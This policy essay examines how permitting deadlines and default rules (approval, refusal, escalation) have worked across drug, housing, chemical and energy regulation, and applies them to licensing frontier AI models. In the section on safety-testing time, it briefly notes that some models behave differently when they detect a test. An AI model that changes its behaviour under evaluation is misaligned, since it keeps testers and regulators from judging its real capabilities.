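An applicant can usually sue over a delay. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, requires courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Sylvester describes a disagreement among the federal appeals courts about missed deadlines. The Tenth Circuit orders the agency to act more or less automatically. The D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction over many agency decisions, considers the missed deadline along with other factors, including the harm the delay causes, whether human health is at stake, and whether an order would pull staff away from more important work. Sylvester prefers the Tenth Circuit's approach because Congress chose the deadline and a court should not reopen that choice.

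Under either approach, a judge can order the agency to decide but cannot tell it what to decide, so an applicant who wins gets a new deadline. Wu explains in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) that courts may also give the agency extra time if it has acted in good faith and could not have met the original deadline. Courts have occasionally found officials in contempt for defying orders to decide, but punishments are very rare.

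The best-known measurements of the effects of deadlines come from *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), by the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell. They studied deadlines for writing regulations, which applied to about 8% of agency rulemakings. According to Wu's summary, a deadline sped up a rulemaking by around 100 days on average, though for many agencies the effect was modest. Even with that speedup, agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for significant actions. Deadlines also made it easier for people to sue the agency and win. Permits may respond differently, since each one has an applicant who is tracking the deadline and losing money while they wait.

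Pennsylvania and Washington refund application fees when an agency misses its published time limit. Michigan's 2018 law refunded only part of the fee, often 15%, but a later directive from the governor provided for full refunds when agencies miss new benchmark times. Refunds have the advantage of not requiring a lawsuit, but they are small compared with what a delay costs a large project, and they would be trivial for a frontier AI developer. A refund could still embarrass an agency or squeeze its budget, which is presumably the purpose of the fee caps in the nuclear order.

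Wu thinks statutory deadlines rely too heavily on punishment. Pressure from a judge doesn't enable an understaffed agency to do more work, so the agency takes people off other tasks. Wu proposes rewarding agencies that finish on time by having courts review their decisions less strictly, or in some cases not at all. Agencies currently gain almost nothing by acting quickly. Of the 103 federal appeals cases Wu found that mentioned both a statutory deadline and the usual standard of review, only two suggested that a court might be more lenient with an agency that had hurried to meet a deadline.

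Nicholas Bagley's *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (2026), a review of the evidence on infrastructure, gives some support to this idea. It concludes that time limits "are unlikely to accomplish much" on their own. Bagley attributes most of the cost to precautions against lawsuits, which a deadline does nothing to reduce. Wu's reward would reduce them, but it would also remove the check on an agency's work just when the agency had the strongest reason to cut corners. Wu accepts that agencies might make worse decisions, and says that the reward may never be appropriate when an agency's aims conflict strongly with those of Congress. An AI regulator run by officials who wanted to approve every model, or none, would fall under that exception.

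### What deadlines do to the quality of decisions

Drug approval offers the best evidence on whether deadlines lead to mistakes. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that fund more FDA reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to acting on most applications within a fixed time. The current goals are ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested the effect in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that once the deadlines existed, FDA approvals bunched up in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning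 (the most serious kind the FDA requires) and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would discontinue at least one dosage form.

These effects are large but very uncertain, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight increase to a very large one. In a letter to the journal, FDA staff said that the dataset contained errors and that the association did not hold in the agency's own data. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and maintained that the pattern remained.

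Carpenter returned to the question with three other colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using a richer dataset. They again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these approvals led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short discussion late in a review, when the difficult questions remain.

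The main objection is that the drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. Reviewers can finish an easy case early, while a worrying side effect keeps them arguing until the deadline. Neither study can fully rule this out, because drugs were not randomly assigned to early or late approval. Even if the objection is right, the results are a warning for AI, because the hardest applications will still be open when time runs out.

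The deadlines also got useful drugs to patients sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that faster access under the 1992 Act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Both sides could be right, since a deadline can produce more wrong approvals and still do more good than harm. For drugs, the harm from a wrong approval is limited because doctors notice side effects and the FDA can withdraw the product. A favourable average would be much less reassuring if wrongly approving an AI system could do irreversible damage.

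### Review time and the speed of AI progress

Unlike the FDA, a regulator of frontier models would have to deal with a field that can change greatly during a single review. The usual measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Four months is a reasonable middle estimate of the doubling time.

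The table shows how much the time horizon of the best models would grow during a review at each of these rates.

| Length of review | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11% | 19% | 26% |
| 90 days | 38% | 67% | about 2-fold |
| One year | about 4-fold | 8-fold | about 17-fold |
| Two years | about 13-fold | 64-fold | nearly 300-fold |

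At the middle rate, a two-year review, the longest NEPA allows for an impact statement, spans six doublings. A 30-day review, the length of the government's access under the June order, spans a quarter of a doubling. The two-year estimates are very sensitive to the assumed rate, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. These uncertainties barely affect the 30-day estimates.

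A model's weights stay the same while it is under review, although people may find better ways to use it. After two years, its developer would probably have built several successors and lost interest in releasing it, so approval would come too late to matter. A regulator that needed two years for each model would in effect be refusing them all. The tests would also become outdated, since one that was demanding when the review began might be trivial for the models waiting behind it. Someone who wants superintelligence prohibited could fairly reply that developers should slow down if the field moves too fast for anyone to check it. That argument supports a refusal or a ban, which a legislature can adopt openly.

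A review deadline has to leave enough time for safety testing, but there is little evidence about how much time that takes. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of later models had only days. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If that is typical, testers would not find such capabilities within a 30-day limit, or within the 12 days between the preview of GPT-5.6 and its reported clearance. The two-month figure is one person's recollection of an old model, and testers now have better tools. But they also have more to look for, because models can carry out longer tasks and some behave differently when they detect a test.

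These numbers suggest a review of a few months. At the middle rate, a 90-day review would set a model back by about three-quarters of a doubling, leaving it still worth releasing. Ninety days would also have been long enough to catch the problems in GPT-4. A regulator could shorten the review by preparing its tests before any application arrives. For example, timing a person on a month-long task takes at least a month, but it doesn't require access to the new model.

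NEPA has a version of this arrangement. An agency can write one broad review of a programme or region and then a shorter one for each project within it. Zapatka and Landau found that impact statements built on a broad review took less time than ordinary ones. But only about 12% of the assessments and impact statements on low-carbon technologies were broad reviews or built on one. The comparison also leaves out the time agencies spent on the broad review itself. For AI, an agency would have to repeat that preparatory work every time the models became too advanced for the tests, which could happen more than once a year at the current pace.

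## What happens when the deadline passes without a decision

A deadline does little for an applicant unless something happens when the authority misses it. Legislatures have tried five rules.

| Rule | What happens at the deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default approval | The application counts as approved | Building projects in California |
| Default refusal | The application counts as refused, and the applicant can usually appeal | Belgian environmental permits around 2000, at the first stage |
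| Escalation | The decision passes to someone else | Environmental permits in Michigan, 2018 to 2024 |
| Hammer | A harsh rule written into the statute takes effect | American rules on hazardous waste |
| No automatic consequence | The application stays open | Environmental reviews under NEPA |

A hammer has to be so unwelcome that people who would normally gain from delay want a decision instead. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set treatment standards for hazardous wastes in stages, ending in May 1990. If the agency missed the last date, companies could no longer dispose of the remaining wastes on land. Industry therefore had a reason to want the standards finished, and the EPA finished them in time. An AI law could use a hammer in the same way by barring new frontier models until the regulator had published its tests, so that developers would lose by stalling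 the regulator.

If a law sets a deadline but doesn't say what happens when it passes without a decision, the outcome depends on whether the activity needs permission. An activity that needs permission stays blocked, while one that is legal until someone objects, such as releasing an AI model in the United States, can go ahead.

### Default approval in California

California adopted default approval in 1977 with the Permit Streamlining Act. If a local authority neither approves nor refuses a development in time, the project counts as approved. The authority generally has 60 days to decide after finding a project exempt from environmental review.

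Under this rule, neighbours could lose their chance to object because an official was slow. The California Court of Appeal described how courts and the legislature responded in *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006). In 1986 a court held that the city of Ojai could not avoid a default approval on the grounds that it had failed to notify neighbours. In 1987 the legislature responded by making default approval conditional on public notice. In 1989 another court held that the original Act had been unconstitutional to the extent that it approved projects without giving affected landowners notice and a hearing.

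Thomas Mahon lost his case because of the notice condition. He had applied in 1999 to build two houses in Montara, California. The county posted notices and wrote to the neighbours, but didn't warn them that the houses would be approved automatically if it failed to act within 60 days. In 2004, with the applications still undecided, Mahon claimed both permits by default. Nobody disputed that the county had missed the deadline, but the court ruled against him because the notices lacked the warning. Under the Act, he could have sent a notice with the warning himself, which would have given the county another 60 days to act.

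The legislature has since dropped the notice condition for default approval, as the text in force in January 2026, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, shows. The authority must still give any notice and hold any hearing that other laws require. Dropping the condition makes default approval easier to claim, but it may also revive the constitutional objection.

Some applicants have won approval by default. The Planning Report (1991) describes a project whose initial environmental study took a city's planners sixteen months. The city attorney advised that the whole environmental clearance should have taken no more than six months, and that the project was therefore approved by law. An official then issued a letter approving six items that the city would normally have had discretion to refuse.

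In January 2025 Santa Barbara's city attorney accepted a homeowner's claim that the city had missed its deadlines and held nine hearings when the law allowed five. The homeowner won approval as a result, and the city cancelled the next hearing three days before it was due. His neighbours sued, arguing among other things that nobody had warned them he could win approval this way. According to the Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Tentative Ruling* (2025), the judge rejected their petition that November.

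In both of these cases the city's own lawyer agreed that the deadline had passed. A city that wants to resist can argue that the review period never began because the application was incomplete, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the application is defective or the city is stalling. In February 2026 San Diego declined to advance a 23-storey tower in Pacific Beach, citing incomplete and inconsistent information, according to ABC 10News' *Opponents claim small win as Pacific Beach high-rise faces new delay*. A leading opponent blamed the developer for supplying conflicting details, while the developer said it was working through the process in good faith. By November a pro-housing group was accusing the city of breaking state law by requiring special approval (Hargrove 2026, *Pro-housing group says San Diego is breaking state law*).

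California deals with part of this through a more limited default. The state housing department's fact sheet *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (HCD, 2026) explains that an application counts as complete if the authority does not rule on completeness within 30 days. The authority also cannot ask for new items when the applicant resubmits. This default is less risky than default approval, because an application wrongly treated as complete must still be reviewed.

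Cities can also delay a decision by prolonging the environmental review, since the deadline for deciding on the project usually runs from the end of the review. In *When Super-Statutes Collide*, Elmendorf and Duncheon (2022) describe a 2021 plan for nearly 500 homes on a downtown parking lot in San Francisco. The city's supervisors voted for more environmental study instead of refusing the project, while making clear that they meant to kill it. Elmendorf and Duncheon regard such votes as disguised refusals. They also point out that the state's Housing Accountability Act treats a missed permit deadline as a disapproval, which the developer can challenge in court. Under another California statute, a city's silence can count as approval, and both rules exist to help the developer.

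Applicants seldom rely on default approval, partly because a developer who builds without a signed permit risks a lawsuit from neighbours. A lender may not want to finance a building whose permit a court could cancel, and the developer will need the same city for later permits and inspections. Under California's newer rules for those later permits, approval is automatic if a state agency misses its deadline, but a developer has to go to court if a local agency does, according to firsttuesday Journal.

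Supporters value default approval mostly as a threat. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, wants states to approve overdue permits automatically and refund the fees, and says that Georgia, Virginia and South Carolina already do so. It thinks a widespread failure to issue permits on time is unlikely. New York's siting office for large renewable energy projects also has a default-approval rule. But the threat can backfire if an agency rejects applications early to avoid approving them by accident. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Time's up* calls this "denial by deadline" and concedes that there is little direct evidence on how permitting deadlines work.

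### Wireless equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, limits how long local governments can take over applications to install wireless equipment. It reserves default approval for the easiest cases. In 2012 Congress provided that local governments "may not deny, and shall approve" changes to an existing tower that do not substantially alter its size. In 2014 the FCC gave them 60 days to act on these requests. If they miss that deadline, the request counts as granted once the company notifies them in writing.

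In 2018 the FCC set deadlines for decisions on small antennas, 60 days for those on existing structures and 90 days for those on new ones, but declined to add default approval. If the deadline passes without a decision, the company has to sue, though the court presumes the delay is unlawful.

The FCC's distinction makes sense. When the law already requires approval, a default does what the local government should have done, but an application for a new structure may raise a real objection that nobody has examined. Even a company with a default grant has reason to be cautious, because the local government can challenge the grant in court and will probably handle the company's next application.

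### New chemicals in the United States

American regulation of new chemicals is the closest test for AI, because the products can be dangerous and Congress reversed what happens when the regulator doesn't act in time. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If the agency took no action, the company could start. Since 2016, the EPA has had to make a formal finding on each chemical's risk before anyone can manufacture it, so a company can no longer start just because the deadline has passed.

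The 90-day limit remains, but the EPA seldom meets it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the agency finished on time in less than 10% of the 1,163 reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. The law lets the EPA extend a review to at most 180 days, but the National Law Review reports that between 53% and 90% of these reviews took longer.

Review times under the old rule are hard to compare with these because production could begin if the EPA did not act within 90 days, so an unfinished review had the same result as a finished one that had found nothing wrong. Congressional auditors reported in 2005 that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of roughly one in nine of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted since 1979. The agency often had little information about a chemical, because companies did not have to test it before submitting it.

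Companies complain about the new rule. For GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), auditors interviewed 19 manufacturers, of which 16 reported delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, ten that it had affected them financially, and six that it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. That advantage could harm safety as well as business, since some new chemicals are safer substitutes. The auditors picked the companies at random but warn that the results do not represent the whole industry.

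The change in the default cannot explain all of the delay, because the 2016 law also gave the EPA much more work on each chemical. The agency blames shortages of staff and money. Its inspector general also found that it had too few staff to finish reviews on time, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, reports that GAO instead faulted the lack of a standardized review process.

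If Congress had kept default approval, the same overworked staff would have recorded fewer missed deadlines, but more chemicals would have reached the market without a proper review. The figures exclude harmful chemicals that reached the market under either rule, so they can't show which rule did less damage. But they suggest that blocking a product until an agency acts is not enough to make the agency act quickly.

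### When the law requires an assessment

Default approval may be unlawful where another law requires the authority to examine each case. The Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia had a two-stage rule for environmental permits. An application counted as refused if the first authority stayed silent, but as approved if a second, higher authority then stayed silent too.

The European Commission challenged the Flemish default-approval rule under five EU directives on waste, water, groundwater, air pollution and environmental assessment. The Flemish government replied that such approvals were rare, and that officials examined every application thoroughly because they knew what would happen if they missed the deadline. This is the best defence of default approval, since the rule does little harm if the prospect of it always leads officials to decide in time.

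In *Commission v Belgium* (2001), the European Court of Justice nevertheless found the system incompatible with the directives, which required authorities "to examine individually every request for authorisation". The court did not ask how often an approval had gone through without an examination. Belgium had not disputed the breach, but it was slow to change its laws. Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, later told Belgium that it was "not enough to be passive", in a statement carried in *Procedure tegen België wegens niet-naleving EU-richtlijnen milieubescherming*.

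The ruling interprets particular directives and does not forbid default approval in general. The EU's 2006 Services Directive makes default approval the normal rule for permits to provide services, with exceptions for overriding reasons of public interest. But the court's reasoning applies well to AI. A law that required a safety assessment of every frontier model but approved any model whose assessment was late would defeat its own purpose.

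### Michigan's permit panels

Under an escalation rule, if the first authority doesn't decide in time, the decision passes to someone else instead of defaulting to approval or refusal. Michigan created such a rule in 2018. An applicant in a dispute with the state's environment department could petition for a review by three experts from a 15-member commission appointed by the governor. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the panel had to convene within 45 days and make a recommendation within another 45, and the department's director then had 60 days to decide. If the director missed the deadline, the panel's recommendation became binding.

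The panel could recommend upholding, changing or reversing the department's position, so a director who wanted a particular result could not count on getting it by waiting. The panel had also finished its work before the director's deadline, so the switch caused no further delay. If a stalled application goes instead to an official who has never seen it, that official has to start from the beginning.

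State officials testified that a petition could take hundreds of hours to review, according to Bridge Michigan. A senator who wanted to abolish the panels called them "just flat-out overhead" because they rarely disagreed with the regulators. Business groups replied that the panels kept the regulators honest. Both may be right, because regulators may work more carefully when outside experts can check their work.

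The Michigan Environmental Council also complained, in *One polluter panel down one to go*, that industry representatives filled the state's environmental review bodies. The law excluded members with certain ties to the applicant, including anyone the applicant had hired on an environmental matter in the previous three years (Michigan Legislature, *MCL 324 1315*, 2018), but a member could still sympathise with the applicant's industry.

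Governor Gretchen Whitmer abolished the commission in September 2024 and moved its functions into the department, according to Michigan EGLE's *Environmental Permit Review*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that applicants must now appeal to the agency that turned them down. Applicants lose more when the agency is late, because no outside recommendation can take effect in place of its decision.

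### Choosing a default

A simple calculation shows when default approval is better than default refusal. Let *p* be the probability that an application still undecided at the deadline is unacceptable, meaning that a fully informed authority would refuse it. Let *L* be the loss from approving an unacceptable application, and *B* the loss from refusing an acceptable one.

Default approval causes a loss only if the application is unacceptable, so its expected cost is *pL*. Default refusal causes a loss only if the application is acceptable, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Default approval is therefore better when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which simplifies to:

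*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The table shows how the answer changes with the cost of a wrong approval, assuming *p* is 5% and a wrong refusal costs $10 million.

| Loss from wrong approval (*L*) | Default approval is better if *p* is below | Expected cost of default approval | Expected cost of default refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (equal to *B*) | 50% | $0.5 million | $9.5 million |
| $190 million (19 times *B*) | 5% | $9.5 million | $9.5 million |
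| $990 million (99 times *B*) | 1% | $49.5 million | $9.5 million |

If 5% of undecided applications are bad and a wrong approval does as much harm as a wrong refusal, default approval causes far less expected harm than default refusal. But default approval causes more expected harm if a wrong approval is 99 times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

Escalation adds a cost, *D*, for the second decision-maker's time and the extra delay. If that person always decides correctly, escalation is best whenever *D* is smaller than the cost of each default. In the last row of the table, it would be worth paying up to $9.5 million for escalation.

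A real decision-maker makes mistakes. Suppose the second decision-maker wrongly approves 10% of unacceptable applications and wrongly refuses 10% of acceptable ones. In the last row, those errors would cost an average of $5.9 million, so escalation would be worthwhile only if *D* were below $3.6 million. Escalation is a poor choice if the second decision-maker knows much less than the first.

The value of *p* has to be estimated from undecided applications, which are usually riskier than the rest. For example, an authority might receive 1,000 applications, of which 20, or 2%, are unacceptable. It decides 90% of the acceptable ones on time but only half of the unacceptable ones, because a worrying test result takes longer to investigate. At the deadline, 98 acceptable and 10 unacceptable applications remain, so the unacceptable share is about 9%, more than four times the original figure. A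 legislature that used the 2% figure could easily choose the wrong default.

Undecided cases are not always riskier. If applications are late only because half the staff left, *p* may be close to the overall average. If the authority quickly refuses obviously bad applications, *p* may be below that average. The default also affects *p*. Under default approval, applicants with weak cases can gain by submitting more documents than the authority can review in time. Under default refusal, an authority can let the deadline pass on good applications that it dislikes, which makes the undecided ones safer on average but leaves more of them wrongly blocked.

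### Which default suits frontier models

For a frontier model, *L* is an average over all the possible results of a wrong approval, most of which would fall short of a catastrophe. If one wrongly approved model in ten caused $990 billion in damage and the others caused none, *L* would be $99 billion. If a wrong refusal cost $1 billion by keeping a useful model off the market, default approval would then make sense only if *p* were below 1%. A regulator could hardly be that confident about a model it had not finished testing.

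These numbers are invented, and a developer might reasonably put *B* much higher. Releasing a medical or scientific model months earlier could save many lives. Refusal also prevents less harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

People who fear human extinction would choose a far larger *L*, which would push the threshold close to zero. But the same formula applies to a decision made after a full review, and no review can reduce *p* to exactly zero. With a large enough *L*, the formula therefore leads to a ban, whether the default is approval or denial. Anyone who wants a procedure that could sometimes approve a model has to say how much risk they would accept.

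OpenAI's proposed federal law uses a kind of default approval when the government's testers are late. The FRONTIER Act favours the developer at a more dangerous point, when the Secretary of Commerce has issued a provisional restriction and lets it expire after 45 days. *p* should be especially high by then, because the Secretary already suspects an imminent catastrophe. The time limit stops an official from using an emergency order to keep a model off the market indefinitely. But the bill could achieve that by passing the decision to someone else on day 45 and keeping the restriction in force for a short, fixed period until that person rules.

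Default approval could still suit minor changes to a model the regulator has already approved, much as the FCC allows it for small changes to existing towers. The regulator would need to define "minor" carefully, because giving a model new tools or removing a safeguard can make it more dangerous even if its weights stay the same.

The case against default approval is strongest when the harm may be irreversible. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can usually switch it off, but it cannot recall weights it has published, and nobody can undo a pandemic that a model helped to start. A refusal can be reversed if the model turns out to be safe, although the model will have been delayed. This difference favours refusal when the authority expects to learn more soon, for example because its tests are almost finished.

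The main objection to default refusal is that it lets an authority veto a model by doing nothing. Officials may prefer this because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a useful product that never appeared. Treating silence as a refusal can still be better than leaving the application open, because it gives the applicant a right of appeal. But, as with other missed deadlines, a court will usually just order the authority to decide.

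Escalating the decision to a second authority answers much of both arguments, because nobody approves a dangerous model by accident and the first authority loses its power over the decision if it stays silent. But the first authority could let hard cases escalate to avoid blame. The second decision-maker would also need to understand frontier models and be independent of their developers, and few people meet both conditions. If it misses its deadline too, the law needs a final default. Belgium chose approval. For a model that could cause irreversible harm, a final refusal with a right of appeal would be safer, and it would apply less often than an immediate default refusal because two authorities would have to miss their deadlines first.

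### The agency's silence and the public's

An agency's silence is weak evidence of its view. The agency may have found a serious problem, lost half its staff or never opened the file. A legislature can still give that silence legal effect, because the agency has a duty to answer and knows the deadline.

Members of the public have no duty to respond to a consultation. If few people respond to one on a new AI model, the rest may approve of the model, not know about it, or think that objecting would be pointless. A regulator therefore cannot treat a low response as either the "strong public buy-in" demanded in the Superintelligence Statement or a public refusal.

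Default approval can let an agency's failure to act override people who would have objected. Mahon's neighbours knew about his houses and objected to them. The court still thought they needed to know that the houses could be approved if the county didn't decide in time, so that they could press it to decide before the deadline.

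## Giving one authority the decision

A deadline binds only the authority it applies to, so a developer who needs permission from five authorities can get prompt approval from four and still wait years for the fifth. Reformers have three ways to deal with this.

A lead agency runs the review for all the agencies involved. It sets the timetable and usually oversees one shared set of documents, but every other agency keeps its power to refuse. A single permit instead gives one authority the decisions that several used to make. An override lets a higher authority approve a project that a town or state has refused, or set aside a local law that forbids the project. Legislatures can combine these devices, as New York has done for wind and solar farms.

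### The arithmetic of several approvals

Suppose a project needs five approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each. If the decisions are independent, its chance of getting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. About two in five such projects would fail, even though each authority approves 90% of them. The same calculation applies to time. If each authority has a 90% chance of finishing within a year, there is about a 59% chance that all five will.

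Independence means that one authority's decision doesn't help predict what the others will do, which is rarely true. Five agencies that read the same test results will tend to agree, and if they always agreed, the chance of passing would be 90%. The chance can fall below 59% if agencies want incompatible things. For example, a wildlife agency might want a road moved away from a marsh, while a heritage agency wants it kept clear of the ruins on the other side. If no two authorities ever refused the same project, the chance of passing would be 50%.

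Most cases probably fall between these extremes. If 90% of projects are safe, and each authority approves 98% of the safe projects and 18% of the dangerous ones, each authority still approves 90% of all projects. But a project's chance of passing all five is now 81%, because the authorities mostly refuse the same dangerous projects.

| | One authority | Five authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects approved | 98% | 90% |
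| Dangerous projects approved | 18% | 0.02% |

Requiring five approvals instead of one blocks about another 8% of the safe projects and stops almost every dangerous one. That would be a poor tradeoff for apartment blocks, where a mistake does limited harm, but a very good one for AI models that might cause a catastrophe. However, the safety benefit depends on the authorities making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the developer's own tests and those tests miss a danger, the extra authorities add delay without making anyone safer.

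Merging permits also leaves the grounds for refusal in place, so a single authority that has to apply the same five legal tests can still refuse a project for failing any one of them. Merging helps because one body has to reconcile conflicting demands, and the applicant knows who is causing a delay.

### FAST-41 and the lead agency

Congress created the Permitting Council in 2015 under Title 41 of the FAST Act, a transport law. The council's programme, FAST-41, covers large infrastructure projects, typically costing more than $200 million, whose sponsors ask to join. A lead agency draws up one timetable for all of a project's federal permits and posts it on a public dashboard. The council's director mediates when agencies disagree about the dates, but each agency keeps its power to refuse a permit.

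Vineyard Wind, an offshore wind farm planned off Massachusetts, went through the programme and was due a final decision in August 2019. The National Marine Fisheries Service, one of the agencies in the review, declined to support the plan because of its effects on fishing. The Interior Department then ordered a wider study of offshore wind and approved the project in May 2021, 21 months late. The extra study may have been justified, but the lead agency had no way to settle the disagreement by the published date.

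Rob Portman, the Ohio senator who co-wrote the law, credited the council with saving projects more than $1 billion. Any such figure depends on a guess about how long the projects would have taken without it. Comparing them with ordinary projects doesn't help much, because FAST-41 projects are unusually large, their sponsors volunteered, and agencies know the White House is watching them.

The permitting law that Donald Trump signed in December 2026 builds on this model. According to the National Law Review (2026), the version that senators introduced in September set deadlines for choosing the lead agency and the agencies that would assist it. A project's sponsor could ask the chair of the Council on Environmental Quality to settle a disagreement, and no court could review the chair's decision. Each agency had to name an official with the power to supervise and speed up its reviews. Agencies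 that missed publication deadlines faced limits on staff travel and rules on how they allocated their work, though the Secretary of Defense was exempt.

These rules provide a way to settle disputes about procedure, but the other agencies still decide their own permits. The bill went further with the states. A state could still refuse a water certification, but on fewer grounds, and could attach only conditions needed for water quality. For pipelines and interstate power lines, it could examine only direct discharges from a specific source and had to ignore sediment stirred up along the route.

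### Britain's single consent

In Britain, a minister decides whether nationally important projects can go ahead. Heathrow Airport's Terminal 5 had needed dozens of separate consents, and ministers approved it in November 2001, more than eight years after the airport's owner applied. The Planning Act 2008 let developers of nationally important projects apply instead for a development consent order, which can grant planning permission, compulsory purchase of land and many other permissions at once. Inspectors have up to six months to examine an application and three to write a recommendation, and the minister then has three months to decide. Local councils give evidence about the effects on their areas but cannot refuse permission.

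Ministers have approved well over nine in ten of the applications they have decided. But the average time to consent rose from 2.6 years in 2012 to 4.2 years in 2021, according to *Delivering net zero, climate resilience and growth* (2023), a report by the National Infrastructure Commission, then the government's adviser on infrastructure.

The stages with legal time limits add up to well under two years, so much of the total comes before the developer applies, when no limit runs. Developers spend that time consulting and gathering evidence, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. The application for the Lower Thames Crossing, a road tunnel east of London, came to more than 350,000 pages. The government also let its main energy policies, which dated from 2011, go out of date, and replacements did not take effect until January 2024. As a result, examinations reopened questions about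 national need that a current policy would have settled. A minister can also extend the three-month deadline just by telling Parliament.

Ministers delayed the decision several times for Sunnica, a large solar farm on the border of Suffolk and Cambridgeshire. Local councils opposed it, and the inspectors recommended refusal. Ed Miliband approved it in July 2024, a week after becoming energy secretary. The single permit had removed the councils' veto years earlier, but it didn't stop earlier ministers from putting off the decision.

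Parliament originally gave these decisions to an independent commission. It abolished the commission in 2012 because the new government thought elected politicians should answer for such choices. This made the decision-maker more accountable but, in cases like Sunnica, also made the timing of decisions depend on politics.

### New York's siting office

New York created a single permit for wind and solar farms years before permitting became quick. A 2011 law known as Article 10 let a state siting board approve projects and set aside local laws it found unreasonably burdensome, and required the board to decide within a year of receiving a complete application. The first wind farm to win approval, Cassadaga Wind, began the process in 2014 and finished in January 2018. By April 2020, when legislators replaced the system, the board had approved only about half a dozen wind and solar projects.

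The new Office of Renewable Energy Siting kept the single permit, the one-year limit and the power over local law. The legislature added automatic approval if the office missed its deadline, and told the office to write standard conditions that would apply to every project. The office also replaced a seven-member board that had two seats for local residents. By mid-2024 it had issued more than a dozen permits.

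The faster pace may be partly due to the state's 2019 climate law, which brought in more projects. The one-year period also starts only once the office accepts an application as complete, and developers can spend a long time on surveys and corrections before that. But the old Article 10 board already had the legal power to override towns, so much of the improvement probably came from the standard conditions, which meant the office no longer had to negotiate basic questions such as noise limits for every project.

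The town of Copake, in the Hudson Valley, sued along with other towns and several bird-conservation groups. They argued that the office had adopted its rules without a proper environmental review and had violated local self-government. A state appeals court rejected the challenge in 2023. The law gives towns a hearing and makes developers pay into a fund that helps towns take part, but it doesn't give towns a veto.

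### Who would decide on an AI model

Several US bodies already have a role in reviewing frontier models, and members of Congress have proposed more. Only one body in the table would issue anything like a single permit.

| Body | Status | Who leads it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Acts under the June 2026 order | A director who answers to the Defense Secretary | Designates models as covered; cannot refuse them |
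| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Exists inside the Commerce Department | A Commerce official | Tests by agreement; cannot refuse |
| Under Secretary for AI Security | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act | An appointee of the Commerce Secretary | Writes rules; the Secretary issues emergency orders |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Board | Proposed in Mark Warner's July bill | A chair whom the members elect | No confirmed power to refuse |
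| Department of Artificial Intelligence | Proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | A cabinet-level official | Must approve advanced models before deployment |

The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and its role under the order is to judge models' cyber capabilities. But a model could pass that test and still help someone make a biological weapon. The NSA would therefore be an odd choice as sole decision-maker, though a valuable adviser to one.

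CAISI has broader experience. It has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws. But according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, so a later secretary could presumably close it. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in law.

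The FRONTIER Act's new office would have to write three sets of rules, each within 180 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions and leaves the Secretary to appoint the head. An office set up in so little detail could easily miss its first deadlines.

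Warner's later bill would create an AI Safety Board. A Republican objection blocked the bill, and Warner has promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A board is harder for one person to control than an office, but it can stall a decision if its members can't agree.

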